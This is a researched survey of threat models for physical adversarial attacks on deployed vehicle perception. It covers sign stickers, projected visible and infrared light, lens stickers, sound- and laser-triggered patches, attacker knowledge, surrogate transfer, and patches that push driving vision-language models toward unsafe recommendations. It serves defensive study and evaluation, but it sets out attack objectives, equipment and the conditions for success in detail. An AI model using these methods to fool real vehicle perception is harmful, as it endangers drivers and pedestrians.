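# Threat models for physical adversarial attacks on deployed perception: what attackers are assumed able to do, and what integrity checks rule out

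## What does a threat model for a physical attack specify?

A perception system is the hardware and software that turns sensor input into a description of a machine's surroundings for other software to act on. Cars use one to report stop signs to the driving software, and face-recognition gates use one to identify people. Many of these systems rely on neural networks. Someone who sets out to mislead a network can often find an input that does, and ordinary testing tends to miss this weakness. Two groups of researchers independently found an effective way to construct such inputs in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

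In a physical adversarial attack, the attacker changes the scene, or the light that reaches the sensor, in a way chosen to make the network err. Researchers have done this with stickers on road signs, printed clothing, spectacle frames and projected light. Whether any of it endangers a particular product depends on what one supposes the attacker can do. Engineers write that supposition down as a threat model: a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, powers and limits, against which they judge the system. (The "model" in this phrase has nothing to do with the neural network, which the same literature also calls "the model".)

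### From the sign to the brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a vehicle's perception into four stages: sensing, data processing, inference and output. A forward-facing camera viewing a stop sign is enough to illustrate all four.

Light reflects off the sign and passes through the lens onto an image sensor, which produces raw readings. Software and dedicated circuits turn those readings into a picture, correcting colour and noise and scaling it to the size the network requires. This processing stage gets too little attention. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of the camera pipeline, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) observe that many attacks are designed without considering some of the pipeline's layers.

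The picture then goes to the detector. YOLO v2, the network that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, divides it into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each of the 361 cells. Each box has a position, a size, a probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes, including "stop sign". The detector multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability, drops every box whose product falls below a threshold, and removes boxes that largely overlap. The remaining boxes give a short list of objects and their places in the picture.

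The planning software works from that list, not from the picture. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, each module relies on the correctness of the one before it. An error in perception can therefore carry through to braking or steering. If every box around the sign scores just under the threshold, the list contains no stop sign, and the planner has no sign to stop for unless a map or a second sensor supplies one.

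An attacker could interfere at any point along the way. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2018), in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, sorted attackers by where they act, with names such as "Sensor Blinder" and "Evil Mechanic". Applied to the stop sign, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| Point in the chain | What the attacker changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | Its surface, or its presence | Reach of the sign |
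| The space between sign and lens | Light on the sign or into the camera | Line of sight |
| The camera | Its position, angle or settings | Hands on the car |
| Image processing and detector | Firmware, code or weights | A workshop's access, or a malicious update |
| The list of detections | The data on its way to the planner | The car's internal network |

Research on physical attacks concentrates on the upper rows. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists three places where an attacker can act: the object, the camera, and whatever lies between them.

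### What makes an input adversarial

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. A faded or snow-covered stop sign can also defeat a detector, but it is not an adversarial example because nobody designed it to do so.

Most work on defences also requires the altered input to be close to the original. An altered version x′ of a natural input x counts only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the two and ε is a small number the researcher fixes. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. The reasoning is that a tiny change cannot turn a stop sign into something else, so if the network's answer changes, the network must be wrong.

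That condition suits stickers poorly because a camera has to detect the alteration from several metres away in uneven light. As Wei and colleagues point out, physical attacks therefore need far stronger changes than digital ones. Researchers tend to replace closeness in pixels with a looser condition on how the alteration looks to people. Eykholt and colleagues allowed marks that anyone could see, provided they resembled graffiti or an effect of the lighting. This is a reasonable substitute, though much harder to measure than ε.

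### Goal, knowledge, powers and limits

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treat constraints as part of capabilities. For physical attacks, it helps to list constraints separately, because some come from the physical world and others from the researcher's choice of what to study.

The attacker's goal is the error they want the system to make. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. For detectors, the distinction that matters more on the road is between hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the system detect an object that is not there. (Eykholt and colleagues call these disappearance and creation attacks.) To hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, the attacker must push the stop-sign probability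 below the threshold in every box of every cell, while an appearing attack needs only one box to score high enough.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker does not know the weights and can at most observe outputs. Definitions vary. Vassilev and colleagues also grant the white-box attacker the training data, and they add a "gray-box" category for someone who knows, say, the architecture but not the parameters. They call the white-box assumptions very strong but justify them as a test against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should work even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. A system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

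The NIST terminology lists six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the data the deployed system receives. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign controls only the last of these, and only indirectly, because the camera and its processing determine how the sticker appears in the pixels.

Some limits on an attack come from the physical world, such as distance, viewing angle, weather and the colours a printer can reproduce. The researcher sets others, for example that passers-by should notice nothing odd or that the attacker never touches the car.

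A complete threat model for the stop sign might be as follows. The attacker wants the detector to miss the sign in most video frames as a car approaches over the last 30 feet. The attacker has a copy of the detector, including its weights, and may put stickers on the face of the sign. The attacker may not remove or cover the sign, touch the car, or alter anything that the car stores or computes. If any of these assumptions changes, the model describes a different attacker, and a different defence might work.

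### From image files to printed paper

Early attacks on neural networks were entirely digital. Researchers altered the pixels of an image file and gave it to the network. This assumes the attacker can write directly to the network's input, which is reasonable for a spam filter, but for a car it would mean the attacker already controls the camera feed.

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier that sees them through a camera. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and altered them to mislead Inception v3, an image classifier whose weights they had. They printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in ordinary indoor light, and automatically cropped out each picture to give to the classifier.

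Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed copies of 102 randomly chosen images, before and after changing their pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier correctly identified 79.8% of the clean images and 36.4% of the altered ones, so the attack lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points. This was the crudest method in the paper, which changes the whole image in one step. A subtler method, which takes many small steps towards the class the network considers least likely, fooled the classifier much more often on digital files but much less often on printed images. Accuracy was 1.0% before printing and 60.0% after. The paper also reports a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right once they have been printed and photographed. At this size of change, the rate was 12.5% for the crude method and 72.2% for the subtle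 one, because finely tuned alterations depend on exact pixel values that the camera does not preserve.

Some conditions of the experiment helped the attacker. The phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and the cropping step aligned each picture for the network. The attacker also knew the network's weights, although Kurakin and colleagues showed a few prints fooling a phone app that ran a different network.

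Two years later, Eykholt and colleagues stated explicitly that their physical attacker controls the environment or the objects in it, but "not the internal sensors and data pipelines of the system". They call this a "stronger" threat model than the digital one, which can mislead newcomers because the attacker is weaker. "Stronger" refers to the restrictions on the attacker, which make a successful attack more significant.

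"Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors" tests attacks on stop signs, extending a method that some of the same researchers had used to make a classifier misread a sign by putting stickers on it. A detector is harder to fool than a classifier because the sign changes size and moves between grid cells as the camera approaches, and the pattern has to work at every size and position. A full-size adversarial poster laid over the sign made YOLO v2 miss it in 85.6% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers on a real sign had the same effect in about 85% of frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed for, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors. The paper reports only preliminary tests of appearing attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there.

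These results held at distances up to 30 feet, which a car at 30 miles an hour covers in about 0.7 seconds. The car would need to have detected the sign well before then. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles and real autonomous cars to later work. Newer networks have long since replaced the ones both papers attacked, but the papers' description of the attacker has lasted.

### Three assumptions, and the word "robust"

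Later work on physical attacks mostly keeps to that description, which contains three assumptions. The attacker knows something about the network, either its weights or only how a similar network behaves. The attacker can alter a physical object or the light in front of the sensor. The attacker cannot change the software, so the code and weights stay as the manufacturer approved them.

Papers differ on whether a physical attacker can tamper with the sensor. Wei and colleagues count tampering with the camera as a physical attack, whereas the attacker in Eykholt and colleagues' paper has no control over the sensor. But the surveys agree in separating these attacks from changes to the network. Wei and colleagues define an adversarial attack as one that fools a trained model without modifying it, unlike a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in the model that appears only when a chosen trigger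 is present. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access from the privileged access needed to modify software or parameters, and they do not assume that one attacker has both. They rate the demands of attacking a camera as low, since the attacker needs a line of sight and something like a printed patch.

A threat model can assume that an attacker knows the weights but cannot change them, because reading and writing are separate capabilities. Monteuuis and colleagues describe an attacker who only eavesdrops on a vehicle's stored data and processing, and whose findings then help whoever attacks the sensors. Integrity checks such as secure boot (a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the signature of the next before running it) and remote attestation (a signed report of what software a device loaded) are meant to detect changes, so they do not stop anyone from studying a copy.

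Carlini and colleagues leave software out for a practical reason. An attacker with no constraints could flip bits in the weights, disrupt the processing pipeline or plant a backdoor, and defences against adversarial examples would be useless, so the threat model has to restrict the attacker in some way. This choice sets the scope of a research field and doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the software in a given car.

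The claim that a system is "robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies these assumptions. One common measure of robustness takes each input x with true label y, finds the altered input x′ within distance D(x, x′) < ε that produces the largest error, and averages these worst errors. Without D and ε, there is no defined set of inputs to search, so the measure can't be calculated. The same applies to physical attacks, where the set consists of things like "stickers of this size, seen from these distances".

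A threat model also makes a defence's claims testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a defence is either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. If a manufacturer says only that its stop-sign detector is robust, a critic can refute the claim by painting the sign black, or the manufacturer can dismiss every successful attack as one it never meant to cover. A stated threat model prevents both. They say an attack outside its limits may still be valuable research but does not break the defence.

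Success rates also depend on the threat model. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, the crude method fooled the classifier on about 64% of photographs when the images were chosen at random, and on about 95% when the attacker could first select images on which the digital version had succeeded with high confidence. The two tests used the same printer, camera and network, and differed only in whether the attacker could choose the images. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, calls attack success rates meaningful only under a defined threat model and warns against comparing them across different ones.

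A precise threat model can still be a poor one, because a defender can make almost any system look secure by assuming an attacker who knows too little or is too constrained to do much. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven published defences, therefore states that a compelling threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the network.

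## What is the attacker assumed able to alter?

An attacker who cannot change a car's software has to alter what its camera captures. Much of the early research assumed the attacker could alter only the object in front of the camera. Later research assumed the attacker had a projector, an infrared lamp, access to the lens, or a way to disturb the camera from a distance with sound or laser light. All of these attacks leave the code and weights unchanged, so they fit the usual description of a physical attack. But they require very different kinds of access, and several work only in conditions that aren't clear from their headline success rates.

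### Stickers on the sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Their attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can stick things on the sign, but controls nothing in the vehicle. The detector experiments in the previous section used a later version of the same method.

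For an image file, the attacker's problem is short enough to write on one line. Let x be the picture, δ the change to it, f the classifier and y* the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here J is the loss, a number that shrinks as the classifier's answer moves towards y*. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it small. Nothing in this expression stops δ from recolouring the sky behind the sign or using a colour that no printer can reproduce, and the result may work from only one camera position. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimise a longer expression:

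λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M is a grid the size of the image, with ones where the attacker may make changes and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the perturbation δ by M removes any change outside the permitted region, such as in the background. The mask also controls how the alteration looks. The researchers shaped it like graffiti, on the theory that people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them.

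NPS is the non-printability score, which the researchers adapted from earlier work on adversarial spectacle frames. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the differences between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, then adds up the products. The product is zero if the colour matches a printable one, because one of the differences is zero, and large if the colour is far from all of them.

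The average is taken over different pictures xᵢ of the sign, so a single δ has to work across varied viewing conditions. Some pictures are real photographs taken from various distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations in brightness, cropping and geometry. Tᵢ moves the pattern along with the sign, so if the sign appears rotated in a picture, the stickers do too.

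These limits differ in strictness. The mask rules out any change outside the sign, while the score only penalises unprintable colours. The average allows a pattern to fail from some positions if it does well enough from others, and some of the printed patterns did fail in this way.

To test the method, Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers. LISA-CNN, a small network that distinguished 17 common American signs, classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the second, GTSRB-CNN, on a German dataset after replacing its stop signs with American ones, because they had no German stop sign to experiment on, and it reached 95.7% accuracy.

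The laboratory tests used photographs of the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. An image counted only if the classifier correctly identified a clean sign from the same position. With black and white stickers arranged like abstract art, LISA-CNN classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 images. With stickers laid out as graffiti lettering, it did so in 10 of 15, and four of the five failures were at 5 feet. GTSRB-CNN gave the intended classification in 80% of images with a set of art stickers.

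In the road test, a phone fixed to a car filmed the sign as the car drove towards it from about 250 feet away at no more than 20 miles an hour, and every tenth frame was classified. The art stickers fooled LISA-CNN in 84.8% of these frames. The stickers made for GTSRB-CNN fooled that classifier in 87.5%, and a full poster over the sign fooled LISA-CNN in every frame.

The researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand to line it up with the pictures they had used to design the pattern, which helped the attacker considerably. When they cropped less exactly, the art stickers produced the intended label in 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label, the classifiers still misread 90% and 100% of images, respectively. In a car, other software would have to find the stickered sign and crop it before a classifier could misread it. Some laboratory successes were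 also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

Results from two small home-made classifiers are weak evidence about a car on sale in 2026. The method has remained more useful, and most of the attacks described below average over viewing conditions in much the same way. It assumes the attacker can alter a sign, which is still the easiest capability to obtain, since it requires only reaching the sign. If a car relies on a vision-language model, the alteration could even be a written command.

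### Camouflage on the attacker's own vehicle

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that relies on the victim car's movement, whereas averaging over viewpoints is meant to make a pattern work despite it. The attacker puts a fixed pattern on a vehicle they control, which may be parked, so they don't have to touch anyone else's property. As the victim's car passes, its cameras view the pattern from a changing angle, and the detector places the vehicle slightly further from its true position in each frame. Tracking software then joins these positions into a path, and the stationary vehicle appears to be pulling into the victim's lane.

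The objective shows why the drift has to be steady. Write dₖ for how far the detected box has shifted in frame k along a chosen direction, and s for a chosen step. The attacker maximises

Σ dₖ − λ Σ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²

The first sum rewards displacement, and the second penalises any frame-to-frame step that differs from s. Tracking tends to smooth out random jumps in the box's position, but equal steps resemble a vehicle changing lanes. Other terms keep the box's size and confidence plausible and the colours printable.

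Ju and colleagues assume that the attacker either knows the weights of the perception network or designs the pattern on a substitute, but knows nothing about the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software. This slightly understates what the attacker needs. The method chooses the direction of the drift by checking which one disturbs a planner most, so the attacker presumably needs some stand-in for the victim's planner.

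Ju and colleagues tested the camouflage by rendering it onto vehicles in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They used 220 scenarios, three camera-based detectors and two sets of downstream software, and report success in up to 87.5% of cases, counting hard braking by the planner as success. For two categories of vehicle and position, they had enough scenarios to test the pattern on ones not used to design it. For the rest, they designed and tested it on the same scenario. That fits an attacker who has picked the spot in advance, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would work on other roads. They did not test a painted car, so it is unknown how the pattern would perform in paint and real weather.

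### Light on the sign

Stickers on a sign affect every car that passes until somebody removes them. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a projector pointed at the sign. The attacker needs a line of sight to the sign but never has to touch it. The attacker can switch the pattern on as a particular car approaches and off afterwards, leaving no trace.

A projector can only add light, so projecting onto the red part of a stop sign mostly yields other shades of red, whereas a sticker can be black. The resulting colour also depends on the daylight, the camera's exposure and the sign's material, so a list of printable colours does not help. Lovisotto and colleagues projected a range of colours onto the sign, recorded how they appeared on camera, and fitted a small network to predict the recorded colour from the surface colour and the projected colour. The search for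 a pattern then uses the network's predictions, which keeps it to colours the camera could plausibly record.

They tried the attack in a lecture theatre, with an office projector two metres from a real stop sign, and varied the ambient light. Two of the networks they attacked were detectors, the fast YOLOv3 and the much slower Mask-RCNN, which was harder to fool. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign when the attacker had designed the pattern for that detector.

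| Ambient light on the sign | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% |

Lovisotto and colleagues put illumination at about 500 lux in an office, roughly 400 lux on a clear day at sunrise or sunset, and about 18,000 lux on a sunny day. The projector is therefore suited to attacks at dusk or on very dull days.

Their road test stayed within that range, with about 120 lux on the sign shortly before sunset. They drove towards the sign on a private road at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, the projection always succeeded against LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two classifiers from the sticker experiments, and in over 77% of frames against the detectors. The projector again stood about two metres from the sign, where a driver would almost certainly notice it. Lovisotto and colleagues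 calculate that a $3,200 projector would work from 7.5 metres away and one costing about $44,000 from 13 metres. Even with the projector farther away, people can see the pattern for as long as it is on.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) paper by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, describes an attack that changes how a sign looks to a camera but not to a passer-by. The attacker shines an infrared lamp through a printed transparent film onto the sign. People cannot see near-infrared light, but camera sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it. According to Zimmer and colleagues, many car makers leave the filter out because it adds cost and makes the camera worse in low light. A camera without the filter records a shift in colour, mostly in the red channel, wherever the infrared reaches the sign.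 The equipment costs less than $50 and fits in a box small enough to hide behind a bush.

This attack can aim for a particular wrong answer, such as a higher speed limit, whereas earlier infrared attackers generally could not choose which wrong answer the classifier gave. The attacker does not need to know the network's weights, only to be able to submit images and observe the scores.

In indoor tests at 1,000 lux, Zimmer and colleagues placed the lamp two metres from the sign and moved an unfiltered camera between four and nine metres away. Attempts to turn a speed limit into a higher one succeeded 100% of the time at 12 of the 17 camera positions and 50% of the time at the worst position. They report success rates of up to 100% across their physical tests, which included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

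Bright daylight also defeats this attack, though it takes more light than it does to defeat the projector. In simulations on German signs, Zimmer and colleagues could get a stop sign misread as a chosen speed limit 76% of the time at 10 lux and 69% at 2,000 lux, but only 15% at 4,000 and about 1% at 5,000. Their physical tests went up to 1,100 lux. A more fundamental limitation is that the threat model also assumes the victim's camera has no infrared filter and the car relies on vision alone.

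### A sticker on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker with a few coloured dots on the camera's lens instead of altering the sign. This assumes physical access to the victim's car, which is a much stronger assumption than access to a road sign. (Someone with access to the supply chain could instead alter the lens itself before the car was built.) But the attacker does not have to visit any signs, because the same dots appear in every picture the camera takes.

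Optics restrict what the dots can do. A camera cannot focus on something touching its own lens, so a small opaque dot shows up as a large, faint blur. Printing a smaller dot makes the blur more transparent without making it any smaller. The fine detail on which digital attacks usually depend is therefore out of reach. Li and colleagues describe each affected pixel as

(1 − α)·x + α·γ

where x is the original pixel, γ the colour of the dot and α its opacity, which is greatest at the centre of the blur and fades outwards.

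Eykholt and colleagues had written physical limits into the objective as a mask and a penalty. Li and colleagues first printed real dots and photographed the blurs, then fixed the size, opacity and softness in their formula to match. The attacker could then choose only each dot's position and which of ten colours it had. This restriction made the attack much less successful. Without it, a digital pattern made a classifier label 83% of street-sign images as "projector", but the pattern needed colours that the researchers could not print on a transparent sticker. Six realistic dots achieved an average of 33% over 50 randomly chosen wrong labels. The gap is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the first is for a single label and the second is an average.

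For the physical test, Li and colleagues filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug through stickered lenses and ran the frames through ResNet-50, a general-purpose image classifier. They made five videos of 1,000 frames, each with a sticker designed to make the classifier give a specific wrong answer for one object. On average, it gave the intended wrong answer in about 52% of frames (43% to 61%, depending on the video) and the correct one in 27%. (The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots.) The person using the camera would probably mistake the blurs for dust. The experiment shows that an attacker could target the lens, but it provides little evidence about what would happen in traffic because it involved neither a vehicle nor an object detector.

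### Sound and laser light aimed at the camera

The next two attacks disturb the camera without touching it. Each pairs a printed patch with a signal that distorts the picture in one particular camera, and the network errs only when both are present. This is meant to let the attacker choose the victim. An ordinary patch affects every passing car, including any with software for spotting patches, so it may be discovered before the intended target arrives.

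The attacker in *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses sound as well as a patch. Cameras with image stabilisation use motion sensors to detect shaking and compensate for it. Sound at a sensor's resonant frequency produces false readings, so the camera corrects for movement that isn't happening and blurs its own picture. The patch is designed to cause an error only when it is blurred in this way. Its objective is mainly the sum L_pos + λL_neg, where L_pos is small if the blurred patch causes the intended error and L_neg is small if the patch has no effect otherwise. To check whether the blur alone could cause the error, Zhu and colleagues played the sound at a camera facing a stop sign with no patch. Even in the five-second stretch of video where this worked best, the detector missed the sign in only 3.3% of frames.

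The attacker has to place the patch and also get the sound to the camera. Zhu and colleagues tried a small sound source fixed to the victim's vehicle about 5 centimetres from the camera, which someone might leave there during maintenance. They also tried an array in a following car about one metre away, which is closer than cars normally follow in traffic, and a larger array at the roadside, up to about six metres away. They assume the attacker has a camera of the same model to practise on.

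They tested the attacks on a small experimental vehicle moving at 5 km/h on a closed road, with a phone on the front as its camera. Each run produced about 300 frames of video, and they reported the share of successful frames in the best consecutive stretch. This measure overstates the overall success rate, although a few seconds of consistent error may be all an attacker wants. When the attacker knew the detector, hiding attacks succeeded in 100% of the best 150 frames and appearing attacks in an average of 86.4%. In separate tests from the roadside, the rates were 93.3% and 91.3%. Success fell with distance, to 70% for hiding attacks and 48% for appearing attacks over the best 50 frames at seven metres. The phones had image stabilisation, so the results apply only to vehicles whose cameras have similar stabilisation.

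*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, NDSS 2025) uses a laser to get more range. Many digital cameras have a rolling shutter, so the sensor records the picture row by row. A laser pulsed in time with the shutter lights up only some rows, which leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. The patch has no effect until the stripe falls over it. The attacker needs a line of sight to the lens and has to keep the beam on it as the car moves, which Liu and colleagues did with tracking equipment and a telescope.

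The abstract gives an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres, with the vehicle moving at 5 km/h. That figure averages hiding and appearing attacks over the best 50 consecutive frames, or less than two seconds of video. It is close to the average for tests in which the attacker designed the patch on the victim's own detector. When tests with patches designed on a different detector are included, the published results average about 70%. Even when the attacker knew the detector, the average success rate of appearing attacks fell from 83% over the best 50 frames to 44% over the best 150. Hiding attacks held up much better, at 98% over the best 150 frames.

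The tests on a parked vehicle have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues ran them with four cameras at about 30 metres and report an average success rate of 88.4% for appearing attacks, but half the results in that average come from runs with the laser off, where success meant that the patch did nothing. With the laser on, the average is 79%, and the lowest result, for one detector with a phone camera, is 23%.

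The tests at higher speeds are more informative because their results include every usable frame. Between 10 and 50 km/h, hiding attacks succeeded in 93.2% of frames on average and appearing attacks in 67.2%. At 50 km/h, the average success rate across all attack types was 56%, because the beam was harder to keep on the lens. The attack worked in light from 119 to 2,237 lux, a wider range than Lovisotto and colleagues' projector worked in.

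In principle, an attacker could also use electromagnetic interference to corrupt a camera's picture, because a strong radio signal can induce unwanted voltages in the circuits that carry the pixel readings. Zimmer and colleagues list it with lasers and ultrasound as a known way to add a disturbance through the camera pipeline, but their own attack does not use it.

Attacks that use sound or laser light cast some doubt on the common assumption that a physical attacker has no control over the sensor. In these papers, the attacker never opens the camera or alters its firmware, but can still control its output to a useful extent. If a threat model specifies only that "the sensor is trusted", it is unclear whether it covers such an attacker.

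### Access, visibility and the choice of victim

An attacker who can reach a sign could also unbolt it, so a crafted pattern justifies the extra effort only if it has some advantage over removing the sign. Mostly, the advantage is that the attack is harder to notice or that the attacker can choose the victim. Either one usually requires more equipment, closer access or stricter conditions.

| Power | Access needed | What people could notice | Can the attacker choose the victim? |
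|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers or a poster on a sign | Reach of the sign | The alteration itself, which may pass for graffiti | No, the pattern stays up for every passing car |
| Fixed camouflage on a vehicle | Control of a vehicle near the victim's route | An oddly patterned vehicle | Only by choosing where and when to park or drive it |
| Projected visible light | Line of sight to the sign from a few metres | The pattern while it is on, and perhaps the projector | Yes, by timing |
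| Projected near-infrared light | A lamp near the sign (two metres in tests), and a victim camera with no infrared filter | Nothing on the sign; the lamp is small enough to hide | In principle, by switching the lamp on and off |
| Sticker on the lens | Hands on the victim's camera | Faint blurs in the picture that resemble dust | Yes, whichever car has the sticker |
| Patch triggered by sound | A place for the patch, and a sound source on the victim's car or within about six metres | The patch; the roadside array is 30 cm across | Yes |
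| Patch triggered by laser | A place for the patch, and line of sight to the lens (up to about 50 metres in tests) | The patch, and possibly the laser light or aiming equipment | Yes |

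## What is the attacker assumed to know about the model?

An attacker with a printer or projector still has to work out what to print or project. There are too many possible patterns to try at random, so the attacker needs a way to tell which changes push the network towards an error. Researchers have often assumed that the attacker has a copy of the network, partly on the grounds that a real attacker could get one. There is less evidence that real attackers could do this than one might expect, but there are other reasons to make the assumption.

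### From full weights to no access

| What the attacker has | How they can search for a pattern |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Calculate how each pixel affects the error |
| Architecture but not weights | Train a network of the same design and attack that |
| The model's answers, with scores | Make small changes and watch the score |
| The model's answers only | Try many candidates and keep those that change the answer |
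| None of these | Attack a different network and rely on the pattern carrying over |

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss on a set of pictures. An attacker who has the weights can run this process the other way round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the picture. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, did this to make a detector miss military vehicles. Each step of their method is

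xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − α·sign(∂L/∂xₜ)]

L is a loss that falls as the detector comes closer to finding nothing in the picture. The derivative ∂L/∂xₜ gives, for every pixel, the direction that would raise L, so the attacker moves each pixel a small distance α the opposite way. Π then trims the total change to the permitted maximum, here 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The weights are valuable because they yield the derivative for all the pixels at once. A single pattern trained on vehicles 1,500 metres away cut the detector's accuracy at other distances by a median of more than 95%. (Van Lier and colleagues overlaid the pattern digitally on every frame, so their attacker also controls the video feed and isn't a physical attacker in the usual sense.)

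An attacker who knows only the architecture cannot compute this derivative, because it also depends on the weights. Knowing the architecture mainly helps them build a better surrogate, a model of their own on which to design the attack.

An attacker who can submit pictures and see scores can estimate the derivative instead. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked driving systems built on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Starting from a patch P, they generated random patterns uᵢ, added and subtracted a small amount σ of each, and compared the results. In its standard form, the estimate is

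∂L/∂P ≈ (1/2Nσ) Σ [L(P + σuᵢ) − L(P − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

If adding a pattern lowers the loss and subtracting it raises the loss, the patch should move towards that pattern. Fernandez and colleagues used 20 random patterns per round for 150 rounds, or about 6,000 queries for one patch. They also describe testing each candidate under five random variations in position, brightness and contrast, which would raise the total to 30,000. The models answered in sentences, so the researchers scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the unsafe answer they wanted.

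An attacker who has the software can easily run 6,000 queries. Showing 6,000 patterns to a parked car at ten seconds each would take almost 17 hours, and the attacker would also need to see what the car had detected each time.

The search is harder if the attacker sees only the model's answers, because most small changes don't affect them. One way around this is to test each candidate on many pictures and count how often the answer changes.

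A "black-box" attacker may or may not be able to query the model. In *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the black-box attacker has no query access and relies entirely on a surrogate model. The paper also describes an attack for which the attacker needs no model. A lenticular print shows different pictures from different angles, so a driver can see one sign while the car's camera, mounted elsewhere, captures another. This attack can work even if the network classifies the camera's image correctly.

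### Designing the attack on a surrogate

Networks trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern that misleads one will sometimes mislead another. An attacker without access to the victim's model depends on this effect, called transfer, and designs the pattern against a surrogate model instead. But the pattern may exploit quirks of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share, and the attacker cannot tell from the surrogate alone whether it does. For example, Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign poster worked much less often outdoors on a second detector than on the one they designed it for.

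Even a very close surrogate guarantees little about how well an attack will work on the deployed model. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) designed patches on one size of the YOLOv5 detector and tested them on a smaller size, trained on the same data and installed in a small test car. They stuck printed patches on a stop sign and recorded the detector's average confidence for the stop-sign label.

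At 30 centimetres, the detector gave the clean sign a confidence of 0.78. The largest patches lowered this by 0.32 to 0.36, but a plain white square of the same size lowered it by 0.27, so most of the effect probably came from covering the sign. Without the plain squares for comparison, these results would have looked like a successful transfer attack. At 60 centimetres, a black square lowered confidence more than any of the three designed patches. At 90 centimetres, the large patches lowered it by about 0.01 at most. D'Urso and colleagues don't report the same physical test on the detector they used to design the patches, so it is unclear how much of the effect was lost in transfer and how much in printing and photography.

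Fernandez and colleagues, by contrast, report that patches transfer between driving models at rates of 73% to 91%. They tested three openly available models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed, and in the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it steer towards a highway barrier.

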